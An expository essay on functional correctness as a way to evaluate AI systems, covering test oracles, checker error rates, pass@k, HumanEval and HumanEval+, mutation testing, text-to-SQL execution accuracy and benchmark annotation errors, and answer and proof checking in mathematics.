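# Functional correctness as a way to evaluate AI: where it is reliable and where it breaks down

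## What functional correctness means and why it is trusted

An AI system's output is functionally correct if it accomplishes the task the user set. A sorting program is correct if it sorts the list, and a restaurant booking is correct if the table is available on the night. The program's style and the politeness of the message to the restaurant don't count. To grade a system this way, an evaluator runs the program or checks the booking system and records whether the output accomplished the task.

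The term "functional correctness" comes from software engineering, where its meaning is narrower than in AI evaluation. *Functional Suitability*, an online summary of the software-quality standard ISO/IEC 25010, separates functional correctness (the product gives accurate results) from functional completeness (its functions cover all the specified tasks) and functional appropriateness (its functions help people get those tasks done). Writers on AI tend to combine all three into the question of whether the task got done. In *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us* (2025), the engineer and author Chip Huyen uses the term for how well an AI system accomplishes its assigned task and calls it the most reliable metric for evaluating AI.

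### Resemblance and judgement

Evaluators who do not test whether an output works usually rely on judgement or measure how closely the output resembles a reference solution, which is a known answer, usually written by hand. BLEU, a score devised for machine translation, measures resemblance by counting the short runs of words that the two texts share. A correct sorting program can score poorly because it has hardly a line in common with the reference. If a copy of the reference has one "less than" changed to "greater than", it scores almost perfectly even though it sorts the list backwards. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* that matching cannot account for the huge number of programs equivalent to the reference. They also computed BLEU for programs by Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, and found that the scores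 of working and broken programs overlapped heavily. They concluded that BLEU may rise without any increase in the share of programs that work.

Judgement means having a person or a second model, called an AI judge, read the output and give an opinion of it. This method can be applied to any output, but human judgement is slow and expensive, and AI judges have biases, such as a preference for long answers. In a variant of the method, the judge compares two outputs and picks the better one. Huyen thinks well of such comparisons, except for questions that have a right answer. A user who asks a mathematical question because they don't know the answer isn't equipped to choose between two candidate answers.

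### Huyen's argument and its limits

Huyen starts with the problem that AI becomes harder for experts to evaluate as it improves. For years, people judged a fraud-detection model by whether it agreed with professional fraud analysts, either directly or through transactions the analysts had already labelled. This method requires access to experts, yet people often turn to AI because experts are too expensive or unavailable. It also requires the experts to be better than the model. Once they are not, the evaluator is like a student marking the teacher's solution. Most people can tell when a first grader's sum is wrong, but few can find the errors in doctoral-level mathematics. Similarly, a gibberish book summary is obviously bad, but judging a coherent one may require reading the book.

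Functional correctness avoids much of this because the evaluator looks at a result. Someone who couldn't have made a program faster can still time it before and after, and someone who couldn't have scheduled a company's computing workloads to save energy can still read the meter. Speed and energy savings are also what the user asked for, whereas a BLEU score or a judge's opinion is a proxy, something measurable that stands in for what the user wants. Chen and colleagues add that programmers already judge code this way, which they consider perhaps the most convincing argument. Programmers write unit tests, small programs that run a piece of code on a given input and compare the result with the expected one, and new code usually has to pass these tests before it is added to the rest.

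Unlike reading a stopwatch, writing unit tests still takes an expert, because the author has to know the right answers. Once the tests are written, grading needs no expert. The same tests can grade any number of programs from any number of systems, including systems that program better than the tests' author.

Huyen therefore advises using functional correctness whenever it can evaluate the task. She thinks coding became such a common use of generative AI because companies can tell whether the generated code works. She also warns that a company that builds only what it can measure may miss uses that matter more, like someone who looks for a lost key under the lamppost because the light is better there.

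Huyen names two limits of functional correctness. First, many tasks, such as writing a good essay, have no well-defined, measurable objective. Second, AI sometimes does only part of a task whose objective is clear, and a part can be harder to grade than the whole, as a single chess move is harder to grade than the result of the game. She expects the second limit to matter less as AI systems become able to complete complex tasks from end to end, which would let more applications rely on functional correctness.

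That prediction seems plausible for tasks where AI has so far done only a small part of the work. It does not help with essays, because being able to generate a whole book does not make it easier to test whether the book is good. Even when AI completes a whole task, there must be an affordable way to check the result. For example, testing a finished bridge design directly would mean building the bridge.

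### What the user wants, the specification and the check

The metric measures whether an output is what the user wants only if the user's intent, the specification, and the check agree. The specification is what the task requires, whether written or implied. The check is the procedure that decides whether an output counts as correct. Suppose a user who wants dinner asks for a table on Friday, and the check looks in the restaurant's database for a reservation with Friday's date. A booking for three in the afternoon satisfies the literal request and passes the check, but it doesn't give the user the dinner reservation they wanted.

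Even when a task has no such vagueness, the tests may not check everything it specifies. Huyen illustrates automatic grading with a function, gcd, that must return the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the largest number that divides both. If gcd(15, 20) does not return 5, the function is wrong, but returning 5 does not prove it correct. For example, a function that subtracts the smaller number from the larger also returns 5 for 15 and 20. It would pass a second test, gcd(12, 18) = 6, but fail a test such as gcd(8, 20) = 4, because it would return 12.

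More tests of the same kind would not have helped. The numbers 15 and 20 are neighbouring multiples of 5, and 12 and 18 are neighbouring multiples of 6. For any such pair, the difference equals the greatest common divisor, so an evaluator who always chose neighbouring multiples could write a thousand tests without catching the fault. The tests need to distinguish the right function from the wrong ones that a system is likely to produce.

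A test can also require more than the task does. Euclid's algorithm, the usual textbook procedure for finding the greatest common divisor, returns −5 for the inputs 15 and −20 when written in the ordinary way in Python, so it fails a test that expects 5. If the user only meant positive numbers, the function is correct for the task, and the test uses an input outside that task.

Evaluators make this mistake in practice. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks, each with a check) in which AI systems rebuild old software from surviving code and written requirements. Its developers found 28 defects in their own checks, and 24 of these caused correct work to fail. In all but one case, they had at first blamed the model. They found one defect when three models independently produced foreign-currency figures that were identical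 to the last bit but differed from those of the reference solution. The reference solution used a scale factor that was missing from the specification.

### The test oracle problem

Software testers met these difficulties long before anyone used AI to write code. In *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970), the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra considered a machine at his university with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers. Trying all 2^54 possible multiplications, at some tens of microseconds each, would take more than 10,000 years. The circuit will perform only a tiny fraction of them in its lifetime, but nobody knows in advance which ones, so it needs to be right on all of them. This led Dijkstra to his well-known remark that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence.

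Taken literally, Dijkstra's remark is too strong. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that a passed test does establish correctness for the input tested, and that a tester can try every input of a function that has only a few. Most programs have too many possible inputs for this. Dijkstra's remedy was to reason about a program's internal structure rather than treat it as a black box. Unit tests check a program's behavior on a sample of inputs without examining that structure.

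Besides choosing the inputs, the tester also has to know the right output, and the procedure for determining it is called a test oracle. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) traces the term to a 1978 paper by William Howden. A later definition by Howden, reproduced on the software-testing site DevelopSense, allows an oracle to be a table, a set of hand-calculated values, a simulation or an informal description of the design. The test oracle problem is the difficulty of finding an oracle. Some oracles come from a formal specification or another artefact, such as an earlier version of the program, while others catch only obvious faults such as a crash. Barr and colleagues write that where none of these is adequate, the last resort is a person who knows what the program is for.

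A tester with a partial oracle can sometimes detect a fault without knowing the right answer. Adding one number to the other does not change their greatest common divisor, so a correct function must give the same result for 15 and 20 as for 15 and 35. A function that subtracts one number from the other gives 5 and then 20, so the tester can reject it. Testers call this metamorphic testing. It catches only faults that break the chosen relation. If the test instead checks that doubling both inputs doubles the result, the subtracting function always passes.

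Language models now write many unit tests, but they still have to get the expected results right, so the oracle problem remains. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (Chu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews 178 publications on the practice and lists the correctness of oracles among the open problems. A model may work out the expected values from the code it is testing. Given the subtracting function, it might record 12 as the expected result for 8 and 20. The faulty function would then pass the test, and a correct one would fail.

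### How errors in the check distort a score

Barr and colleagues call an oracle sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. In general, no oracle is both. A check makes a false acceptance when it passes an output that does not accomplish the task, and a false rejection when it fails an output that does. Let *a* be the share of wrong outputs the check accepts, and *b* the share of correct outputs it rejects.

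Suppose a system truly succeeds on a share *p* of its tasks. Of those successes the check passes a share 1 − *b*, and of the failures, which make up 1 − *p* of the total, it passes a share *a*. The evaluator therefore sees

observed pass rate = *p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*a* = *a* + *p*(1 − *a* − *b*).

With *a* = 0.10 and *b* = 0.20, a system with a true success rate of 0.60 scores 0.10 + 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.52, and a system with a true rate of 0.70 scores 0.59. Both scores are too low, and the gap between the systems shrinks from ten points to seven. With the same check, a flawless system would score 0.80 and one that never succeeds would score 0.10.

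Whether a score is too high or too low depends on the system as well as the check. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the same formula for AI judges and show that the two kinds of error cancel when the true rate equals *a*/(*a* + *b*). The check overstates success when the true rate is below that point and understates it when the rate is above. In the example, the errors cancel at a true rate of one third. For a lenient judge with *a* = 0.30 and *b* = 0.10, they cancel at 0.75, so most weak and middling systems look better than they are.

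The factor 1 − *a* − *b*, which statisticians call Youden's index, is the share of a true difference that shows up in the check's results. *VerifierBench* (2026), a benchmark for the checks themselves, uses it as its main score, expressed as a percentage, and a check that passes everything gets zero. The factor varies considerably in practice. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of checks that developers use in training language models. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, one rule-based answer checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model in the same role rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. If two systems truly differed by ten points, the measured gap would be about nine points with the rule-based checker and about five with the language model.

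A checker's error rate can change with its settings. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) audited mathematical answer checkers and found that the acceptance rate for answers in scientific notation ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the configuration. Each configuration behaved as its designers intended, but evaluators almost never say which one they used when they publish scores.

An evaluator who knows *a* and *b* can reverse the distortion by subtracting *a* from the observed rate and dividing by 1 − *a* − *b*. An observed rate of 0.52 gives (0.52 − 0.10)/0.70 = 0.60. Lee and colleagues take this correction from Rogan and Gladen's 1978 work and estimate *a* and *b* from a sample of outputs that people have labelled by hand. This labelling reintroduces some expert labour, and the corrected rate becomes unstable as 1 − *a* − *b* approaches zero.

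A check can also rank systems wrongly if it errs more often on one than on another. Suppose system A truly succeeds on 70% of tasks and system B on 65%, and the check accepts 10% of wrong outputs from each. B writes its answers in the format the check expects, so the check rejects only 5% of B's correct answers but 20% of A's. A then scores 59% and B scores 65%, even though A is the better system. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found uneven error rates in real data. On biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, one AI judge had a Youden's index of 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on another's. Correcting both models' scores with a single set of error rates can then make the comparison less accurate. In Fiedler's case study, such a correction gave a confidently negative difference between two models when the true difference was positive.

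## Short programs and database queries, checked by running them

Until about 2019, most researchers who had models write code from descriptions graded the code by how closely it resembled a reference solution. Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues (2019), in *SPoC*, ran the code instead. Their model translated pseudocode, a line-by-line description of a program in plain English, into C++. The model might write "if (b)" where the reference solution had "if (b == true)". When b is a true-or-false value, the two lines do the same thing, but an exact-match score counts the shorter one as an error, and BLEU penalises it. To grade a line, Kulal and colleagues substituted it for the original line in the reference solution and ran the program's tests.

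"SPoC: Search-based Pseudocode to Code" graded whole programs with tests from Codeforces, a programming contest website. The system could try up to 100 combinations of candidate lines and check each against public tests, which raised its success rate from about 25% to 44.7%. A program counted as a success only if it also passed hidden tests, which could catch wrong programs that happened to pass the public ones.

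### HumanEval

HumanEval, the benchmark Chen and colleagues released with Codex in 2021, made running code the usual way to grade it. It has 164 Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. The model gets the first line of a function and a short description, and writes the rest. One problem asks for the sum of all the odd numbers in even positions of a list, so that 5, 8, 7, 1 gives 12 (Python counts positions from zero). The researchers wrote every problem by hand because Codex had trained on code from GitHub, which already contained solutions to many published problems. They had to run the programs in a sandbox, an isolated environment, because nobody had reviewed the code first. The overlapping BLEU scores mentioned earlier come from these problems, on which broken programs often scored higher than working ones.

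Asking a language model to judge code is a more recent alternative to running it. Nechnech, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared the two as sources of training data in *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization*. They labelled individual functions in a program as right or wrong, either by running tests or by asking a language model. The language model marked too many functions as wrong, and code models trained on its labels did worse than those trained on the test results.

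In 2021 the largest Codex model solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with 100. GPT-3, a general language model, solved none. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2023), a survey, records 67% for GPT-4 and more than 90% for the best system at the time. CodeSOTA's *HumanEval*, a web page that tracks results, puts the top score in 2026 at about 99%, which leaves one or two problems unsolved. Even a model with 1.5 billion parameters, an eighth of the size of that Codex model, scored 68.9% in tests by Nechnech and colleagues. HumanEval can still show that a small model has basic competence, but it no longer distinguishes between the leading ones. The problems have also been public for five years, so newer models may have been trained on them.

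High scores on short exercises don't carry over to larger pieces of code. *Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks* (Rahman, Khatoonabadi and Shihab, 2025) tested seven models on writing classes, which are bundles of related functions and data. The models got 84–89% right on an existing set of made-up classes and 25–34% on classes from real open-source projects. They did about equally well on real classes written before and after their training data ended, so contamination doesn't seem to explain much of the gap.

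### What pass@k measures

The 70.2% that Codex reached with 100 attempts is a pass@100 score, where pass@k is the estimated chance that at least one of k outputs passes the check. Chen and colleagues drew a larger number n of programs per problem (200 in their case), counted the number c that passed, and calculated the chance that k programs picked at random from the n would include at least one that passed. They could have drawn only k programs per problem and recorded whether any passed, but the result would have varied a lot from one run to the next.

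There are C(n, k) ways to pick k programs out of n. A pick fails only if all k programs come from the n − c that failed, and there are C(n − c, k) ways for that to happen. The chance of at least one success is therefore

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

and the benchmark score is the average of this over all problems. Suppose 3 out of 10 programs pass and k is 5. There are C(10, 5) = 252 ways to pick five programs, and C(7, 5) = 21 of them contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252 = 0.917.

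Calculating pass@5 directly from the observed pass rate, as 1 − (1 − c/n)^5, gives too low an answer on average. With c/n = 0.3, it gives 0.832. This method treats the five programs as draws with replacement, so the same failed program can come up twice. Suppose a model passes half the time, so that its true pass@2 is 0.75, and an evaluator draws just two programs. Both fail a quarter of the time, one passes half the time, and both pass a quarter of the time. The method gives 0, 0.75 and 1 in these cases, which averages to 0.625. The formula above gives 0, 1 and 1, which averages to the correct 0.75.

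Even a perfect estimate of pass@k overstates what most users receive. It counts a problem as solved if any of the k programs passes, which assumes that somebody can pick out the right one. The evaluator can do this by running the tests, but a programmer who asks for a function usually has no tests yet and wants one answer. Chen and colleagues measured the difference with Codex-S, a version of Codex with further training. When they generated 100 programs per problem and used the tests to choose among them, Codex-S solved 77.5% of the problems. When they instead chose the program to which the model gave the highest average probability per token (a word or piece of a word), it solved 44.5%. A single attempt solved 37.7%, so the extra 99 programs would have added about 7 points for a user without tests and about 40 for a user with them.

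The gap remains in recent work. *FlexSQL* (2026) describes a system that answers questions by writing database queries. On Spider2-Snow, a benchmark of questions about company databases, the system scored 55.2% with one attempt and 78.7% on pass@8. A majority vote among the eight attempts, which doesn't require knowing the right answer, scored 59.7%.

Some users do have a few tests, such as the worked examples that come with contest problems. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), a DeepMind paper on a system for programming contests, uses a metric that lets the system generate any number of programs, choose among them using the worked examples, and submit at most ten. The paper treats pass@k as an upper bound on what a system can achieve with k programs.

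A large k also makes weak tests more harmful. Suppose a problem is beyond a model's ability, and each wrong program it writes has a 2% chance of passing the tests. The model then has a 2% chance of getting undeserved credit with one attempt, but about an 87% chance with 100 independent attempts (1 − 0.98^100). A model's attempts tend to resemble each other, so the real chance would be lower, but it still rises with every attempt.

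### How many wrong programs the tests accepted

The AlphaCode researchers checked by hand how often programs that passed a benchmark's tests were still wrong. For each of several benchmarks, they took 50 problems that one of their models had apparently solved and examined one passing program for each. They found that 30% of the programs were wrong on HumanEval and 60% on APPS, a larger collection of programming problems, even though APPS had more tests per problem (about 21, compared with about 8).

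These percentages are shares of the accepted programs, whereas the false acceptance rate *a* in the previous section is a share of the wrong programs. With only 50 programs per benchmark, the HumanEval figure has a margin of error of about 13 points either way. The researchers had drawn 200 programs per problem for HumanEval and 10,000 for APPS, which gave wrong programs many chances to be accepted. With one program per problem, the share of accepted programs that were wrong would probably have been smaller.

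Their own benchmark, CodeContests, started out no better, with 62% of accepted programs wrong. To improve it, they altered existing test inputs by changing numbers or swapping characters, then ran 30 correct human solutions on each new input and kept it only if all 30 gave the same output. They also dropped problems that still had too few tests. The average number of tests per problem rose from 12.4 to 203.7, and the share of accepted programs that were wrong fell to 4%. Another 42% gave correct outputs but were too slow for the contest's time limits. These count as false acceptances if the specification includes a time limit, which is true of contest problems but not of most HumanEval problems.

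Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, did the same for HumanEval on a larger scale. In one example, a function must return the elements two lists have in common, sorted and without repeats. ChatGPT's program sorted the elements and then converted them to a set, a data type that doesn't keep its elements in order. In the original tests, results such as 2, 3, 4 happened to come out in order anyway, but when both lists were 6, 8, 1, the order was wrong.

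Liu and colleagues found such inputs by asking ChatGPT for about 30 difficult inputs per problem and having a program produce up to a thousand variations on them. This raised the average number of tests per problem from 9.6 to 764.1. (Chen and colleagues counted only 7.7 original tests per problem, partly because four problems used more than 100 random inputs each, which raised Liu's count.) Liu's team ran the reference solution to get the expected results. For 83 of the problems, they also specified which inputs were valid, such as positive numbers only, so that the new tests would not reject a program for mishandling an input outside the task.

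On the larger test suite, HumanEval+, GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2% and ChatGPT's from 73.2% to 63.4%. Across 26 models, pass@1 fell by up to 19.3% of its original value and pass@100 by up to 28.9%. Pass@100 fell sharply for weak models, as the arithmetic above suggests. StableLM, a small open model, dropped from 15.8% to 11.9%, while ChatGPT dropped only from 94.0% to 91.1% because its hundred attempts usually included one that worked.

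The new tests changed some rankings too. Phind-CodeLlama, an open model, went from trailing ChatGPT by 1.9 points to leading it by 3.7, a lead of six problems out of 164. WizardCoder-CodeLlama went from a tie with ChatGPT to a 1.2-point lead, but that is only two problems and could easily be chance.

### Faults in the reference solutions

Liu and colleagues also rewrote the 164 reference solutions, compared their versions with the originals, and found defects in 18 of the originals. Five mishandled unusual inputs such as an empty list, three were too slow, and ten had faulty logic. One of the ten, meant to check whether a date is valid, had a condition of the form "the month has 30 days and the day is below 1 or above 30". Python groups "and" before "or", so the program rejected every date with a day above 30, including 31 December 1999. None of the original tests used such a date, so the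 fault had gone unnoticed.

Adding tests would have made a fault like this more harmful. An evaluator who generates a thousand dates and takes the expected results from the faulty program will sooner or later include 31 December, and every correct program will then fail. Requiring 30 human solutions to agree, as the AlphaCode researchers did, guards against one person's mistake but is possible only where many people have already solved the problem.

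### Mutation testing

An evaluator who adds tests needs a way to tell when they are good enough. Programmers often use coverage, the share of a program's lines or branches that the tests run. But a test can run a line without checking that it does the right thing, so testers also use a more demanding method, mutation testing. A tool makes many mutants, which are copies of a correct program with one small fault each, such as "<" changed to "≤". The tests kill a mutant if at least one of them gives a different outcome on the mutant than on the original. The mutation score is the share of mutants killed, leaving out any that behave exactly like the original.

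Suppose a function uses the condition "age ≥ 18" to decide whether a customer is old enough to buy a ticket. Tests with the ages 10 and 40 run every branch, so coverage is complete. The mutant "age > 18" gives the same answers for both ages, so only a test with the age 18 can kill it.

The method assumes that tests which catch small artificial faults will also catch real ones. Liu and colleagues provide some evidence on this, from trying to shrink their huge test suite without losing its effect. GPT-4 scored 88.4% on the original tests and 76.2% on the full suite. It scored 86.0% when they kept only the tests needed for coverage, and 82.9% when they kept those needed to kill the mutants. Keeping tests that had caught wrong programs by other models was the best single criterion, bringing the score down to 78.7%. Each reduced suite had only 11 to 14 tests per problem. The choice of tests mattered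 far more than their number, and real mistakes guided that choice better than artificial ones.

Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026) examined this directly with newer models in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*. Five models wrote 233,300 programs for problems from four benchmarks. For half of the programs, the researchers used descriptions with deliberate defects such as missing requirements. They compared the programs' outputs with those of the reference solutions and identified 73,785 faulty programs. Most of the faults were easy to expose, so the researchers kept only the 6,066 hardest. They then had a model write tests and assembled small suites that reached the highest available coverage or mutation score.

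Suites assembled for mutation score contained an input that exposed the fault in 32.2% of cases, compared with 32.9% for suites assembled to run every line and 38.9% for those assembled to run every branch. But the tests detected only 1–2% of the faults. The model had seen the faulty code when it wrote the expected results, and it often recorded the faulty output as correct. When the model was given only the task description, detection improved by around 6.6% on average.

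The 1–2% figure would be misleading for benchmarks in general, because the researchers chose hard faults and minimal test suites, and because a benchmark with a sound reference solution gets its expected results from that solution. But such a benchmark still needs an input that exposes the fault, and roughly two thirds of these suites lacked one despite meeting the usual standard of adequacy.

*TestSuiteBench* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents write tests from a specification, describes a case where an agent left out such an input. An agent based on Anthropic's Opus killed a mutant with a test that gave the program two input files. An agent based on OpenAI's Sol tested with only one file and missed the mutant. Sol's mutation score stayed low even when the agent could run a correct program to get the expected results, which suggests that it had trouble coming up with the right inputs.

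### Database queries and execution accuracy

Evaluators can also check database queries by running them. In a task called text-to-SQL, a user asks a question in ordinary language, and the system writes a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. The survey *Recent Advances in Text-to-SQL* (2022) notes that researchers compared query results as early as 1996. Others later compared the text of the queries instead, because two different queries can return the same result by accident.

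*Spider* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) is one of the standard benchmarks for the task. Eleven college students wrote 10,181 questions and the matching queries for 200 databases, and the databases used for testing did not appear in the training data. The best model at the time matched 12.4% of the reference queries. Spider's original metric splits the model's query and the reference query into clauses and checks that both contain the same ones. The order of the clauses doesn't matter, but the metric still rejects a correct query that uses different clauses.

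*Can LLM Already Serve as A Database Interface?* (2023) introduced BIRD, a benchmark that adds background knowledge to its questions, such as what a code in a column stands for. T5-Large, an older language model, answered 9.7% of the development questions correctly without this knowledge and 19.8% with it. BIRD measures execution accuracy. The evaluator runs the system's query and the reference query on the same database and accepts the system's query if the results are identical.

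That test establishes agreement on one database. Suppose a user asks which employees earn the most, and two systems write these queries:

`SELECT name FROM employees ORDER BY salary DESC LIMIT 1`

`SELECT name FROM employees WHERE salary = (SELECT MAX(salary) FROM employees)`

The LIMIT query sorts the employees by salary and returns the top one. The MAX query finds the highest salary and returns everyone who earns it.

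| Employee | Salary in database 1 | Salary in database 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90,000 | 90,000 |
| Ben | 70,000 | 90,000 |
| Carla | 60,000 | 60,000 |

On database 1, both queries return Ana. On database 2, the MAX query returns Ana and Ben, while the LIMIT query returns only one of them. An evaluator who has only database 1 accepts the LIMIT query, although it gives an incomplete answer whenever there is a tie.

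People who write reference queries make the same mistake. *SALUS* (2026), which presents a system for finding errors in text-to-SQL benchmarks, includes a BIRD question that asks for the account numbers of the oldest female clients with the lowest average salary. Several accounts qualify, but the reference query ends in LIMIT 1 and returns only one, so a system that lists all of them fails.

A wrong query can return the same result as the reference query by accident. *Taming SQL Complexity* (2025) describes a query that should select employees who earn more than 50,000 but omits that condition. If everyone in the test database earns more than 50,000, the result is the same. Such accidents are especially likely with sparse databases, because many different wrong queries return nothing and so match a reference query that also returns nothing.

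Execution accuracy also rejects useful answers. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) lists answers that fail because they give 0.83 where the reference has 83%, or names where the reference has ID numbers. An exact comparison of results passed 54.2% of one system's answers on BIRD. When GPT-5.4 graded the answers with access to the reference, it judged 1,105 of 1,515 (73%) correct, excluding unclear answers and ambiguous questions. GPT-5.4 also makes mistakes, so 73% is not the true rate either, but an answer that differs from the reference only in format still answers the question.

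### Testing on many databases

A query is equivalent to the reference query if both return the same result on every possible database. No procedure can decide this for all pairs of queries. *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites* (Zhong, Yu and Klein, 2020) proposed an approximation called test-suite accuracy, which compares the two queries on a carefully chosen set of databases.

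To choose the databases, they used the idea behind mutation testing. They made small changes to each reference query, producing an average of 94 "neighbour" queries. If the reference selects people aged 34 or over, one neighbour selects those over 34 and another those aged 33 or over. A program then generated random databases, seeded with values near those in the query, and kept a database only if it distinguished the reference from a neighbour that earlier databases had not. To rule out all the neighbours in this example, the databases must include people below, above and exactly at the age limit.

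Testing on a single database failed to distinguish 5% of the neighbours from the reference, and testing on 1,000 random databases reduced this to below 1%. Most of the remaining neighbours were equivalent to the reference. Zhong and colleagues then applied the method to 21 systems from Spider's public ranking. They examined 100 queries on which their metric disagreed with the clause-matching one, and theirs was right every time. Clause matching wrongly rejected 2.5% of queries on average and 8.1% for the worst-affected system. It also ranked one of the better systems below five less accurate ones.

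How well the method catches wrong queries depends on its neighbours and its random data. In the salary example, the LIMIT query wouldn't be among the neighbours, because it differs from the MAX query by more than one small edit. Zhong and colleagues also describe a generator that draws most numbers from an enormous range, so two employees would rarely tie for the top salary. For both reasons, the LIMIT query could well pass. Test-suite accuracy also compares each query with the reference query, so it can misjudge queries if the reference is wrong.

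*SpotIt* (2025) replaced trial runs with formal verification, which reasons mathematically about whether two queries can ever return different results. As expected, this exposed wrong queries that the usual tests had passed, but a significant portion of the disagreements between generated and reference queries came from faulty reference queries or ambiguous questions.

### Wrong references and wrong rankings

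In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how common such faults are. An AI agent examined each question and its reference query, running further queries on the database to check suspected errors. Two of the researchers independently checked everything the agent flagged, and all four discussed any disagreements. They found errors in 263 of the 498 examples (52.8%) in BIRD Mini-Dev, an official subset of BIRD. In Spider 2.0-Snow, the company-database benchmark mentioned above, they found errors in 76 of the 121 examples with public reference queries (62.8%).

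Many errors came from misunderstanding the data or the subject. In BIRD, annotators treated "K-12", which includes kindergarten, as a synonym for grades 1 to 12. Another BIRD query was meant to find the slowest lap in a race, but it sorted lap times stored as text. Text sorting puts 11 minutes before 2 minutes, so the query is wrong, but no lap in the data was long enough to reveal the error. In seven Spider 2.0-Snow questions, a system had to remove quotation marks from its output to pass, although this requirement was not in the questions.

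Other audits of BIRD found lower error rates. *MCI-SQL* (2026) corrected by hand 412 of the 1,534 examples in BIRD's development set, or 27%. In *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, GPT-5.4 judged only 10.5% of the references wrong. The rates differ partly because Jin and colleagues count an ambiguous question as an error, while GPT-5.4 put ambiguous questions in a separate category. The human reviewers also had an agent that could query the database, which helps find errors that the query's text doesn't reveal.

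The 62.8% figure for Spider 2.0 applies to an earlier version. XLANG Lab, which maintains the benchmark, has since fixed a problem in its evaluation code and updated the affected scores. Jin and colleagues say the reference queries were revised in October 2025, after their audit.

Jin and colleagues tested whether errors in BIRD change how systems rank or just lower all their scores equally. They took a random sample of 100 examples from its development set and corrected the 48 that had faults. In six cases they also changed the data so that wrong queries would no longer pass by accident. They then ran 16 open-source systems on both versions. CHESS rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to a tie for first. OpenSearch-SQL fell from second place to eleventh, and the average system moved five places. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.32, where 1 means identical order. With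 only 16 systems, that is too weak to distinguish from chance. The corrections caused these changes, since both versions used the same 100 questions, but a different sample might have produced a different order.

The systems moved by such different amounts because some of them made the same mistakes as the annotators. In five questions that asked for a count, the reference query left out the instruction to count each item only once. CHESS included it and was marked wrong. SFT CodeS-15B, a fine-tuned model, left it out in two of the same questions, and both of its answers counted as correct until the researchers fixed the references.

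## Mathematical answers and machine-checked proofs

Most mathematics benchmarks, like the text-to-SQL ones, check only the result, the number or formula at the end of a model's solution. A computer can check proofs much more strictly by verifying every step.

### Matching the final answer

GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, has whole numbers as answers. MATH has harder problems from school competitions, with answers that include fractions, square roots and formulas. AIME, an American competition that evaluators reuse as a benchmark, allows only whole numbers from 0 to 999. For all three, a program extracts the final answer and compares it with the reference, without checking the working.

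A model that writes 1/√2 where the reference has √2/2 is right but fails an exact comparison. The same happens with 0.5 for 1/2, or "x = 3" for "3". To avoid these false rejections, evaluators write rules that convert answers to a standard form, or use algebra software that subtracts one expression from the other and tries to simplify the difference to zero. Neither method recognizes every correct answer, which is why the rule-based checker in Gupta and Joshi's survey rejected a tenth of the correct answers on MATH-500.

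Algebra software can also be too lenient. If a question asks a model to factor x² − 5x + 6, the reference answer is (x − 2)(x − 3). But if the model just copies x² − 5x + 6 from the question, the software accepts that too, because the two expressions are equal. AIME avoids both problems, but only by leaving out questions whose answers aren't whole numbers.

A blind guess on AIME has a one in a thousand chance of being right, so undeserved credit more often comes from bad reasoning. Suppose a question asks for the largest number of regions you can make inside a circle by marking five points on it and joining every pair with a straight line. With one, two, three and four points, the numbers are 1, 2, 4 and 8. A model that assumes the number doubles with each added point will answer 16, which is correct. But the same rule gives 32 for six points, when the true number is 31.

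The model did the task if the user only wanted the number for five points, but not if the user wanted a method that works for other numbers of points. The check gives the same result either way. Final-answer matching can't be used to grade proofs, because the question already states the conclusion.

### Grading written proofs

By early 2025, reasoning models were doing very well on AIME-style tests. *Proof or Bluff?* (2025) tested 11 of the best on that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, which has six problems and requires full proofs. Human experts gave Gemini 2.5 Pro about a quarter of the points and most of the other models less than 5%. The models often generalized a pattern from small cases without proving it, which is the mistake that goes unnoticed in the circle question.

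That weakness didn't last long. In July 2025, an advanced version of Gemini officially reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which also grades full proofs. By October 2026, an OpenAI model was writing proofs for research problems that had been open for decades. The study is still good evidence about the check, because the models' AIME scores did not indicate how poor their proofs were.

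*Proof or Bluff?* tested language models as graders and found that they gave points for wrong or unjustified steps. Human experts can't keep up with checking proofs, because research papers can run to hundreds of pages and an AI system can now produce hundreds of papers at once.

### What Lean checks

A formal proof is one that somebody has checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, notes that a person could do this by hand in theory, but there are so many steps that people use software. The most popular such software among mathematicians is Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant. Here is a complete Lean theorem:

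`theorem plus_zero (n : Nat) : n + 0 = n := rfl`

The part before ":=" is the formal statement that n + 0 equals n for every natural number n (in Lean, these are 0, 1, 2 and so on). The part after ":=" is the proof. "rfl" is short for reflexivity, and it works here because both sides are the same under Lean's definition of addition. The proof covers every n, whereas a unit test would check individual values such as 7 or 1,000.

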